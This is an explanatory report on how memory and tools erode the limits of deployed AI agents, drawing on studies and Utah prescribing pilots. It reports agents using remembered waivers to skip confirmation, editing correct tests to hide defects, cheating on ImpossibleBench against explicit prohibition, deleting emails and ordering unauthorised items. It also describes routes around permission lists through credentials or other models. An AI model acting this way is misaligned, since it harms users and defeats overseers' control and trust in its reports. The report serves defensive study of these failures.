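To measure the effect, Liang and colleagues had five Claude models carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to bother. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note to help this user in future sessions. The researchers then placed the note at the start of a new session with a far more serious task. A model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. The later tasks included instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

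In 200 of the later scenarios, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In another 100, the user was unavailable, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 35% to 58%, depending on the type of scenario. The table gives averages for all five models over the 200 scenarios in which the agent should have asked.

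| Model | No memory | Raw transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to cancel a home-care visit because a relative will be there that day. The records show that the visit includes eye drops and that the relative has no training. Sonnet 4.6 pointed this out in all ten runs without memory, but cancelled the visit in all ten runs when its memory contained a note from a deletion chore.

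All the chores involved coding, but half of the 200 scenarios came from everyday life, and the two halves gave similar results. This is good evidence for the third premise of the erosion argument, that stored context transfers to unrelated requests. A remembered waiver can apply to almost any action, unlike the knowledge in a product leaflet, which is useful only for questions about that product.

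Even when the user had not waived anything and only asked the agent to prioritise speed "here", most notes recorded this as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to the task at hand. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in more than half of the scenarios.

In both the Sonnet and Opus families, a waived confirmation affected the newer model much less than the older one. If this trend continues, the problem may shrink as models improve, although the results for other kinds of memory are less encouraging. GPT-5.6, which the researchers tested separately, also took more unsafe actions with notes in every comparison.

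### Whether writing or reading is at fault

Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 of the notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Depending on the Claude model that wrote them, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule for future sessions.

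Notes at the three lowest levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at the highest level, so having agents write narrower notes would probably help only a little. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes stated a standing rule, yet its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions. A note at one of the three lowest levels can still be broader than the original instructions, which usually sat at the second-lowest level. An owner who checks the notes only for sweeping language would miss many of the harmful ones.

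Writing notes more carefully would not be enough, because even raw transcripts, which leave nothing out, raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from almost nothing to 33%. On tasks that involved a single item, notes did 4 to 20 times as much damage as transcripts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that somebody had supposedly reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts. The researchers could not explain why the two kinds of task differed. A refund assistant that works through a daily list of approved returns has a job similar to the batch tasks, so storing full transcripts might protect it less than the averages suggest.

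### Memories of kindness and of repaired tests

A memory can also change how an agent judges work, which matters if its job is to assess claims. In a second set of experiments, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. The notes from these conversations made all five Claude models more likely to prefer the user's poem over a better one. Sonnet 4.6 chose the weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, and the notes from those conversations made the models more critical. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

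Fable 5 barely reacted to notes waiving confirmation, but with the second kind of note it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. A model's resistance to one kind of memory therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. At the shop, an assistant that remembers a grieving customer's request for gentleness might accept doubtful claims too readily, though nobody has tested this.

The third set of experiments concerned the procedure of repairing outdated software tests. The agents first made ten repairs in which changing the test was the right thing to do. They then met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken. In one, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents could not edit the program, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. The researchers counted how often an agent instead changed the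 test so that it no longer detected the fault.

They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table's last column gives the change in the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Defect hidden, no memory | Defect hidden, transcripts | Defect hidden, notes | Change in cheating with notes |
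|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | +4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | +16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | +19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | +45 points |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | +1 point |

On ImpossibleBench, notes affected the newer model in each family more, the reverse of the pattern for waived confirmations. Some of these differences arise because the researchers counted runs that reached a message limit as honest, and notes changed how many runs reached it. Among finished runs, Opus 4.7's cheating rate rose only from 88% to 95%, so most of its 19-point increase came from finishing more often. Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, so notes affected it more than the table suggests. The rise for Opus 4.8, from 60% to 95%, remains under either way of counting.

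The ImpossibleBench instructions explicitly told agents not to modify the tests, which makes the result especially relevant to a narrow deployment. In one run, Sonnet 5 obeyed at first, but after two failed submissions it consulted its notes, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory line. Without memory, it left that line alone in all six runs. With memory, it followed a remembered procedure over a written prohibition in its current context. An agent would have to do the same for a note to override the shop's €50 rule.

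### Memories that never mention permission

A memory can affect an agent's actions even if it contains no permission or procedure. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) pairs professional tasks with memories about a user's private life. "Biased" memories here are stories that all reflect one trait: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. "Neutral" memories, such as that the user drinks black coffee, are equally detailed but reflect no such trait.

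One user takes three-minute showers, skims novels and never backs up his phone. He asks the agent to merge a supplier's product list into a live catalogue. The agent has to choose how thoroughly to validate the data, how carefully to look for duplicates, and whether to save a copy first. Let $P^*$ be the set of such critical settings, and $D$ the set of those for which the agent chooses a worse value than it did without memory. The degradation rate is

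$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|}.$$

Suppose that, with the biased memories, the agent switches validation from "comprehensive" to "quick" and the duplicate search from "deep" to "fuzzy", but still saves a copy. Two of the three settings have become worse, so $r = 2/3$.

Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the average rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones. Some of the settings were controls on the agent, such as whether a colleague had to approve a change. A story about a man who renovates his house without letting anyone check his work could lead an agent to skip that approval. Nobody had given the agent permission to skip it, and the agent was still doing its assigned task.

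The scenarios were deliberately extreme. A model rewrote each one up to three times to increase the effect on GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the version that a model judge scored highest. Only 15 of the 105 scenarios are first drafts. The rewriting also encouraged memories to share words with the settings, such as "quick". When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove the words shared with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The figures show that models are susceptible, but scenarios this extreme provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

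The effect also persisted when three common memory systems chose what to store from a conversation. They often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, much like the overbroad notes in *The Memory Trap*. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B suggest why the biased memories are so effective. The memories shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty, and shifting them back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

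### How limits disappear as a memory is rewritten

The experiments so far test a memory after it has formed. A long-running agent also rewrites its memory, and each revision can lose a restriction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls it "privilege drift" when a permission granted for one purpose silently comes to cover another.

Summaries can widen what an agent takes to be permitted by leaving out prohibitions. When an agent's context fills up, the software around it usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and then discards the original. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules, including one against using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In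 records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover a prohibition that someone mentioned only in conversation.

This has happened outside the laboratory. Cerruti and colleagues report that in February 2026 an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its context was summarised. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

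In the paper's own experiments, one model reads an organisation's records, in which managers grant, narrow and withdraw permissions, and writes a memory. A second model then handles a request using only that memory. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a manager later limits this to lunches. An accounting entry then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds the refreshments to the stored permission, and the second places an order that nobody authorised.

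When the first model saw all the records at once and stored permissions in a structured form, the second carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests. This rose to 27.7% when the first model updated its memory piece by piece, as a working assistant would. With free-text memories, the rates were 1.3% and 14.9% respectively. A model that updates its memory piece by piece never sees the old records again, so it carries its mistakes forward.

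Repetition was one cause. In histories that differed only in how often somebody mentioned a permission that was no longer valid, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no mentions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four, so the rate did not rise steadily with repetition. At the shop, colleagues who reminisce about the kettle recall might unintentionally lead the agent to treat the waiver as still valid.

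Memory errors can also narrow what an agent does. In one experiment, researchers fed the second model's decisions back into the memory over three rounds. The first model treated some of these log entries as evidence of permission, but unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. Legitimate actions fell by 14 points compared with a control. A shop's assistant could similarly issue fewer proper refunds as its records accumulate, which would count against a simple version of the erosion argument.

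### What carries over to a narrow deployment

The rates in *The Memory Trap* apply only when a user waives a check, the agent writes the waiver down, the note is present during the next task, and that task falls outside the note's proper scope. The experiments met all four conditions by design. They loaded the note automatically, much like products that read a notes file at the start of every session, but unlike those that search a large memory. If the shop's memory returned the kettle waiver for 5% of other large refunds, and the assistant acted on it 80% of the time, 4% of those refunds would go through without approval, which is far below 80% but still costly.

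The tasks were also simulated, and the models were general ones that had not been restricted to a particular job. They were told in general terms to be careful, whereas a refund assistant would have a specific limit in its system prompt. Models might follow a clear limit more reliably, although the ImpossibleBench runs show that they can violate a clear prohibition too.

How much a wider permission matters depends on how the developer narrowed the model. Unlearning and distillation can leave the refund assistant ignorant of medicines, but they don't stop it from sending €900. In these versions, a misleading note can unlock only what the model or its tools can already do. The version that relies on instructions alone still has nearly all the general model's abilities and is limited only by what it takes to be permitted. A note such as "staff are happy for the assistant to help with anything"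 could, in principle, lead it to help with programming, medical advice and everything else at once.

None of these experiments measured whether stored notes lead an assistant with a fixed job to take on unrelated subjects. That would be the most direct way for a narrow deployment to become general again, and most of the deployments that Pan and colleagues surveyed rely on prompts. The memories in the experiments led agents to skip checks, misjudge work or choose careless settings, mostly within tasks that a user had requested. The closest evidence is that refusals weakened after an assistant accepted one off-topic question, but this happened within a single conversation.

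### What the tested remedies cost

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helps only partly. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, such an instruction lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, while the rate with neutral memories was 0.07. They also tried a separate small model that removed irrelevant memories before the main model saw them. This filter removed every biased memory in their benchmark, where the personal stories were unrelated to the work. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. A shop's notes are nearly all about refunds, so they would resemble the harder cases.

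Cerruti and colleagues tested ways to keep false permissions out of structured memories that a model updates piece by piece. The table shows how often the deciding model carried out unauthorised and authorised requests, before and after each remedy. The starting figures differ slightly because the first two rows weight the three fields of work equally, while the last two weight them by number of requests.

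| Remedy | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the memory from the full records after every three updates | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |
| Tell the writer to record only permissions from an authorised approver | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Delete any permission whose sources include someone without authority | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
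| Have the model extract changes and let ordinary code apply them | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |

Rebuilding looks best, but the writing model must read up to three times as much text, and the benefit may not last. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The instruction to the writing model worked well in purchasing and finance but roughly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where it caused more updates to fail and left old permissions in place. Deleting doubtful permissions would make the refund assistant safer but might stop it doing almost half of its proper work.

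*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a finer approach. It labels each remembered claim with what the claim binds, how much authority its source had and whom that authority covers. The system checks these labels when it retrieves the claim and again when the agent calls a tool. A label could stop the agent from treating a customer's remark as a manager's approval. It would help less if a manager did waive approvals for one afternoon but the label left out the time limit.

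Liang and colleagues suggest storing the occasion with each permission and asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, but they did not test either idea. The study by Zhang and colleagues offers some indirect support for asking. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less.

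Asking every time would also recreate the interruptions that led users to waive confirmation. Standing rules set by the user are a possible compromise, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a rule that suited one case did not fit a later one. The shop could reduce the problem by making waivers expire. The manager would set an end time when granting a waiver, and the software would delete it then, so the assistant would not have to remember that the recall was over. The software would also have to delete any summary or note the assistant had written about the waiver.

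## What tools add, and fixed limits on their use

An expiry time on a waiver works because ordinary software deletes the waiver, whatever the assistant's notes contain. Software around a model can enforce limits, but it can also add abilities the model never had. A distilled refund assistant with no pharmacology in its weights could answer a dosage question on its first day if the shop gave it a search engine.

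### The ability of a model and the ability of a system

A model's ability is what it can do with its weights and context alone. Customers use the model only as part of a system, whose ability also depends on its memory, its tools and the software that runs them.

Let $B(T)$ be the system's score on some set of tasks when the tools in the set $T$ are connected, with the memory held fixed. The contribution of one tool $k$ is then

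$$B(T) - B(T \setminus \{k\}),$$

the drop in the score when a tester disconnects that tool and nothing else. This can mislead when tools overlap. Suppose the refund assistant can search the web and can also open a folder of product leaflets. It answers 10% of questions about vitamins with neither tool and 60% with either one or both. Disconnecting the search engine changes nothing, and neither does disconnecting the folder, although together they add 50 points. A tester therefore has to remove tools in groups as well as singly.

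Unlearning, data filtering and distillation all lower a model's score without tools, $B(\varnothing)$, but may barely change its score with tools, $B(T)$. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, the unlearned model with tools outscored the original model without them.

### What each kind of tool supplies

Search tools supply a model with facts, which can improve its answers. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights on factual questions, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. Access to Wikipedia raised its average score from 2.15 to 2.95 on one set of questions. On a second set, web search raised it from 3.30 to 3.68 at best.

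For a narrow deployment, the range of facts a tool can supply matters more than the size of the gain. The assistant's records mostly concern refunds, but a web search can find public facts on almost any subject without anyone pasting them in first.

Code execution lets a language model compute exactly, for example by running a program to add up 340 refunds instead of adding them digit by digit and risking an error. The model still has to write the program correctly, so code execution helps most when the model can already code. Providing a finished script removes that requirement, as in *FinSkillBench*, where the largest gain came in the field whose package contained a tested program.

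Files give an agent working memory, though an empty file adds no facts or skills. With a file, an agent can work through 10,000 orders in batches and keep a running total, even though the orders would not all fit in its context at once.

A call to a general model supplies nearly everything. The narrow assistant only has to pass the question on and copy out the reply. If it forwards a share $f$ of out-of-scope requests intact, and the general model scores $G$ on them, the system scores about

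$$f\,G + (1-f)\,B(\varnothing).$$

With $f = 0.9$, $G = 80$ and $B(\varnothing) = 10$, the result is 73, no matter how thoroughly the developer narrowed the weights. A shop could add a route to a general model without noticing, since a translation or summarising service may run on one.

### Why computational universality settles little

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an existing language model with unlimited external memory can carry out any computation without changes to its weights. This seems at first to favour the erosion argument.

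A model that reads texts of limited length and always gives the same reply to the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can't check whether an arbitrarily long row of opening brackets is followed by equally many closing ones, because it would need a different state for every possible count. A Turing machine avoids this problem by using a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads the symbol at its current position, and a fixed rule determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape.

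Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The memory served as the tape, and Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B applied the rules.

1. Ordinary software fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. The model completes the prompt with a short line that gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. A simple pattern-matching program copies these into the memory.
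4. The cycle repeats until the next instruction is "halt".

In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state has the same rule for both symbols, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model completed every one correctly. Each step uses one of these prompts, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so the simulation stays exact for any number of steps.

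The model only interprets simple if-then lines, so everything specific to the computation must already be on the tape. A refund assistant that could complete those 29 lines would be computationally universal, but it would know nothing about drugs until somebody wrote a pharmacology program into its memory. The theorem shows that suitable memory contents exist for any computation, but the erosion argument holds only if ordinary refund work would put them there.

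The construction is also impractical. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as "brittle", reports that some other models failed, and could not get reliable results from conditionals with an "else" part. Newer models presumably do better, but each step still takes a call to the model. At one call a second, a million steps would take more than eleven days. A model that made an average of one mistake in 10,000 steps would complete a computation of that length without error only about 37% of the time.

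A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), argues that the need for pattern-matching software weakened the earlier result, and that universality does not require an external memory. If so, universality can't measure what an external memory adds.

### Search can weaken refusals

Tools can also change which requests a model refuses. Yu and colleagues gave five models the same harmful or biased requests with and without access to outside information. The table shows refusal rates for one of the two sets of harmful requests. In the last column, the agent also had instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

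| Model | No tools | Wikipedia | Web search | Wikipedia and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 70% |

The margins of error run from 6 to 12 points, so GPT-4o-mini's small drop with Wikipedia could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. A copy of Llama modified to remove its refusal behaviour refused 58% of these requests, only slightly fewer than the ordinary Llama did with a search tool.

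A single retrieved document caused most of the fall in Llama's refusals. Refusals changed little more when the agent could search four times and read ten documents each time, or when the search results were better. Web access did not significantly affect the safety of answers to harmless requests.

The cause is less certain. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat a request as something to summarise, or the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. The comparison between no tools and one document can't separate these effects, because the text and the instructions were introduced together. All five models are now old, and the largest open one has seven billion parameters, although the researchers found the same kind of decline in Gemma models with up to 27 billion.

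A search engine could therefore give the refund assistant trained to refuse the dosage and also make it less likely to refuse. This extrapolates from harmful requests to off-topic ones. Unlike slow erosion, most of the change would happen on the day the shop connected the tool, so the shop should repeat its off-topic tests then and not wait for month six.

### Limits that no context can widen

The shop can place some limits where the model's reading has no effect on them. Suppose the model reads context $c$ and proposes the action $a(c)$, and separate software runs the action only if it is on a fixed list $P$:

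$$\text{executed}(c) = \begin{cases} a(c) & \text{if } a(c) \in P,\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The executed action is always in $P$, whatever $c$ contains. Six months of notes can change which permitted action the assistant picks, much as stories about a hasty user changed agents' tool settings, but they can't add an action to the list. VALID's certificate for replies also covers every context, but it only bounds a probability, while the list completely prevents any action that isn't on it.

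Each entry on the list also has to limit the details of the action. For example, "refund up to €50 to the card that paid for the order" rules out a single €900 refund, which "refund an order" would permit. An assistant could still refund €900 in eighteen payments of €50, so the software also has to keep a running total for each order.

An assistant can bypass a permission list if it has access to credentials that allow more than the list does. A credential is a password or key that proves to a service that the caller may use it. Suppose one program enforces the list, but the assistant also has a code interpreter that can read the shop's payment key. It could then write code that contacts the payment company directly, without going through that program. The shop can prevent this by using a key that the payment company accepts only for small refunds.

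Credentials are an exception because they can appear as text in the context. If a colleague pastes an administrator's password into a chat and the memory keeps it, the assistant can log in as an administrator, provided some tool lets it enter a password. It is safer for the software to attach credentials itself, without showing them to the model, and to give the model no tool that accepts them.

The shop also has to block access to other models. A code interpreter with open internet access can reach a general model as easily as any other website, so the interpreter should connect only to named addresses, or to none. A refund assistant can also reach a general model through another agent. If it can message the company's general office assistant, it can request anything that assistant can do.

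For every action they cover, these limits defeat the fourth premise of the erosion argument, that nothing outside the model stops it.

### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines a fixed limit on treatments with human review. Nolla Health runs an AI system that issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, but only for treatments applied to the skin. The company's clinicians handle any other medicine, its chief medical adviser told KSL in an interview for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

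The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month contract between two state agencies and the company. It relaxes certain rules for the company's AI services "solely as outlined in the Proposal", which is attached to the contract. The relief does not cover services the proposal leaves out, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal.

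Physician review, by contrast, loosens in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of them.

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Two | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
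| Three | Later patients | None given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The reviews and the limit to topical treatments guard against different mistakes. If software enforces the limit, the system can't prescribe a strong oral drug, whatever a patient writes in the questionnaire. But it can still prescribe an acne cream for a rash that isn't acne. Only a reviewer can catch that mistake, and most cases in stage three won't get a review.

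The safety target is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If $n$ patients have no serious adverse events, the highest true rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 patients that is about 3%, and for 500 about 0.6%. The physicians in stage one can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so a clean record there reflects their work as well as the AI's. Stage two is the first test of the AI prescribing on its own.

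The contract binds the company, and the software has to enforce the limit separately. A prescription form that accepts only a fixed list of topical products would enforce it in every context, but a system prompt instruction to prescribe topical products could fail in all the ways that prompting fails.

Another Utah pilot restricts the kind of action the AI can take more than the range of drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI system from the company Doctronic that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. A renewal repeats a decision that somebody has already made, while Nolla's system makes the initial decision.

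Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he would like to lower the minimum patient age from 18 to 13, and that the company is exploring adding birth control. These changes would widen the deployment's scope considerably, but people would have to propose them and the state would have to agree, and an agent's accumulated notes would play no part in that process.

### Free text and general-purpose tools

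Permission lists work worst when a permitted action can carry almost any content. The refund assistant has to write to customers, so its list includes an action such as "send a message to the customer who opened this case". The software can check the recipient and the case number, but the list permits the message whether it explains a refund, contains a computer program or gives instructions for taking tablets.

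A menu with $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information per use, so a menu of 16 refund reasons carries at most four. A 200-character text field, where each character is one of about 95 that a keyboard can type, carries up to $200 \times \log_2 95 \approx 1{,}300$ bits. "Take two tablets every six hours with plenty of water" fits easily in that field.

A prescribing system could have the same gap. If the form has a free-text space for directions, a system that can select only acne creams could still write advice there about other medicines. The treatment plan that accompanies a prescription would need its own limit for the same reason.

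General-purpose tools are harder to limit because one entry on the list of permitted tools can allow an enormous number of actions. A shop might permit a code interpreter for working out return deadlines, but the interpreter will also run any other program. A list of three tools that includes an open interpreter therefore allows more than a list of fifty single-purpose tools. Even a tool that only sends tickets to the technical team can let the assistant get a poem or a diagnosis, if a general model answers the tickets.

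Permission lists therefore suit the €900 refund much better than the medical advice. A payment is a distinct action that software can recognise by its amount and recipient. Whether advice is harmful depends on what the words mean, which software has to interpret. A filter on replies or an output certificate can help, but both make errors.

The shop could remove the free text altogether. The assistant would choose from approved message templates and fill in only a date, an amount and an order number. For deadlines, it would get a calculator that takes two dates and returns the days between them. Even a model with complete medical knowledge could then do little with it in this job. (An agent that wanted to smuggle out a message could spell it through a long series of menu choices, but ordinary drift gives it no reason to.)

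### The cost in usefulness

Staff have to handle any conversation the templates don't fit. If the templates covered 85% of the shop's 1,000 conversations a month and staff spent six minutes on each of the rest, that would take them 15 hours a month. These numbers are invented, but a shop could estimate its own coverage by counting how many past replies a set of templates would have covered. The uncovered cases are probably the unusual ones, such as a gift with no packaging, that the shop wanted a language model to handle.

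Restricting search has a drawback too, because the assistant loses facts it would have found. The shop could limit search to a checked set of delivery rules, product pages and consumer law, which would keep most of the useful facts and exclude most of the rest. This might not protect refusals, though, because even one retrieved Wikipedia page was enough to weaken them in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

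Human review is more flexible than any list, but it takes labour for every case. In Utah's first stage, two physicians check each prescription from a service that sells for $4.99 a month, a price that can hardly cover the cost of the reviews. The service will save work only if the reviews are relaxed. The restriction to topical treatments adds no work per prescription, but patients who need a tablet still have to wait for a clinician.

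Staff who keep running into a limit will ask for exceptions, and an owner who grants each one may end up with a list of permitted uses that covers everything the model can do. The shop could adopt Utah's rule that nobody widens the scope without a signed change, and rerun its off-topic tests before each new entry takes effect.

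## Measuring and monitoring changes of scope over time

Many owners will watch for changes in scope using the log they already keep of what went wrong each month. The number of problems logged can rise steeply even when the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Why a rising count proves little

Suppose the refund assistant receives 1,000 requests a month and answers half of the medical questions it should decline. In March, 2% of requests are such questions, so it wrongly answers 10. By August, the shop sells more vitamins and the share has risen to 6%, so the assistant wrongly answers 30. The count has tripled only because customers are asking more medical questions.

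Al-Tawaha and colleagues met this problem in a real mailbox. They gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages ran from January 2000 to August 2001, a period in which the volume of email surged and the subjects became more sensitive. The running total of violations, such as leaked information and unauthorised promises, rose for an agent with a memory. It also rose for an agent without one. (A running total can't fall, so even a constant error rate produces a rising line.)

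The agents with memory committed more violations than the agent without it, which suggests that memory did some harm. But the later emails were also more difficult, so we can't tell from this gap whether the harm grew as the memory filled.

### The trigger-probe protocol

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test requests fixed and let only the memory change. They call the requests probes.

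1. They reset the agent and empty its memory.
2. They replay the first $\ell$ interactions of the history, and the agent stores what it normally would.
3. They freeze the memory, so that the test can't add to it.
4. They put 40 probes to the agent with this frozen memory.
5. They put the same probes to the same model, with the same settings and no memory.
6. They repeat the process with a longer stretch of history, in steps of 200 interactions.

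Let $U_a(x,\ell)$ be 1 if memory design $a$ causes a violation on probe $x$ after $\ell$ interactions, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set of probes $T$:

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x,\ell).$$

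Suppose 12 of 40 probes get unsafe replies when the model has memory. Three of those probes also get unsafe replies without memory, and another gets an unsafe reply that has no source in the memory. Excluding these four leaves 8 of 40, so the rate of unsafe replies attributed to memory is 20%.

In one of their examples, an agent had handled two emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other offering a different employee £25,000. These offers were summarised in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that was in neither email and that nobody had authorised.

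The rate doesn't measure memory's net effect on safety, because it counts only harm and leaves out the violations that memory prevents.

### Results for eight memory designs

The researchers compared eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two invented histories of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. The rate typically rose as the history grew, but how steeply it rose varied a great deal. On the invented histories, four designs reached about 30% to 50%, while a buffer that keeps only recent items stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 5% to 15%, but the designs ranked in the same order.

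The researchers also scored each design from 0 to 1 on how it works, without looking at the safety results. The table shows three of those scores for the five designs whose trends they highlight.

| Memory design | Preference for recent items | Search by meaning | Summaries among retrieved items | Trend in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Term Memory | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Flat |
| Long-Term Memory | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Steep rise |
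| MemTree | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Steep rise |
| Self-Controlled Memory | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Steep rise |
| Generative Agents | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Steep rise |

Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the trend to broad searches through old material and the use of summaries. Their scores support the first explanation much better than the second. Long-Term Memory returned no summaries, yet its scores still rose steeply, and Generative Agents returned few. Summaries can cause particular errors, such as the £20,000 promise, but the trend doesn't seem to depend on them.

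A rising rate might also come from the order of events, for example if the harmful interactions happened to come late. To test this, the researchers kept the amount of history fixed and shuffled it, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then completely. The upward trend largely survived the block shuffle. After the complete shuffle, several designs still rose strongly, although MemTree, which sorts its notes into a tree as they arrive, dropped a good deal. Overall, the content of the accumulated history mattered more than its order.

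### How far to trust the rates

The percentages are not estimates of how often a deployed agent goes wrong. One set of probes consisted of harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run. Choosing probes this way raises the failure rates. If the pilot used long memories, it could even create a trend, because it would favour probes that fail late. A second set, drawn at random, is better evidence. Its failure rates were lower but rose in the same way.

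The labels also overcount violations. A language model judged the replies, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of them. The model caught every memory-induced violation that the annotator found, but the annotator confirmed only half of those the model reported, and only 29% on the registrar's history. If that 29% holds for all replies on the registrar's history, a reported rate of 40% means a true rate of about 12%.

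The researchers argue that these errors raise every rate equally and so can't produce a trend. That is plausible but not certain, because in some of the errors the judge mistook a student's own records for somebody else's, and a fuller memory might return such records more often. The audit sorted the errors by dataset and type but not by memory length. The annotator's own labels confirm that memory does harm, with 83 unsafe replies among the 855 without memory and 177 with it.

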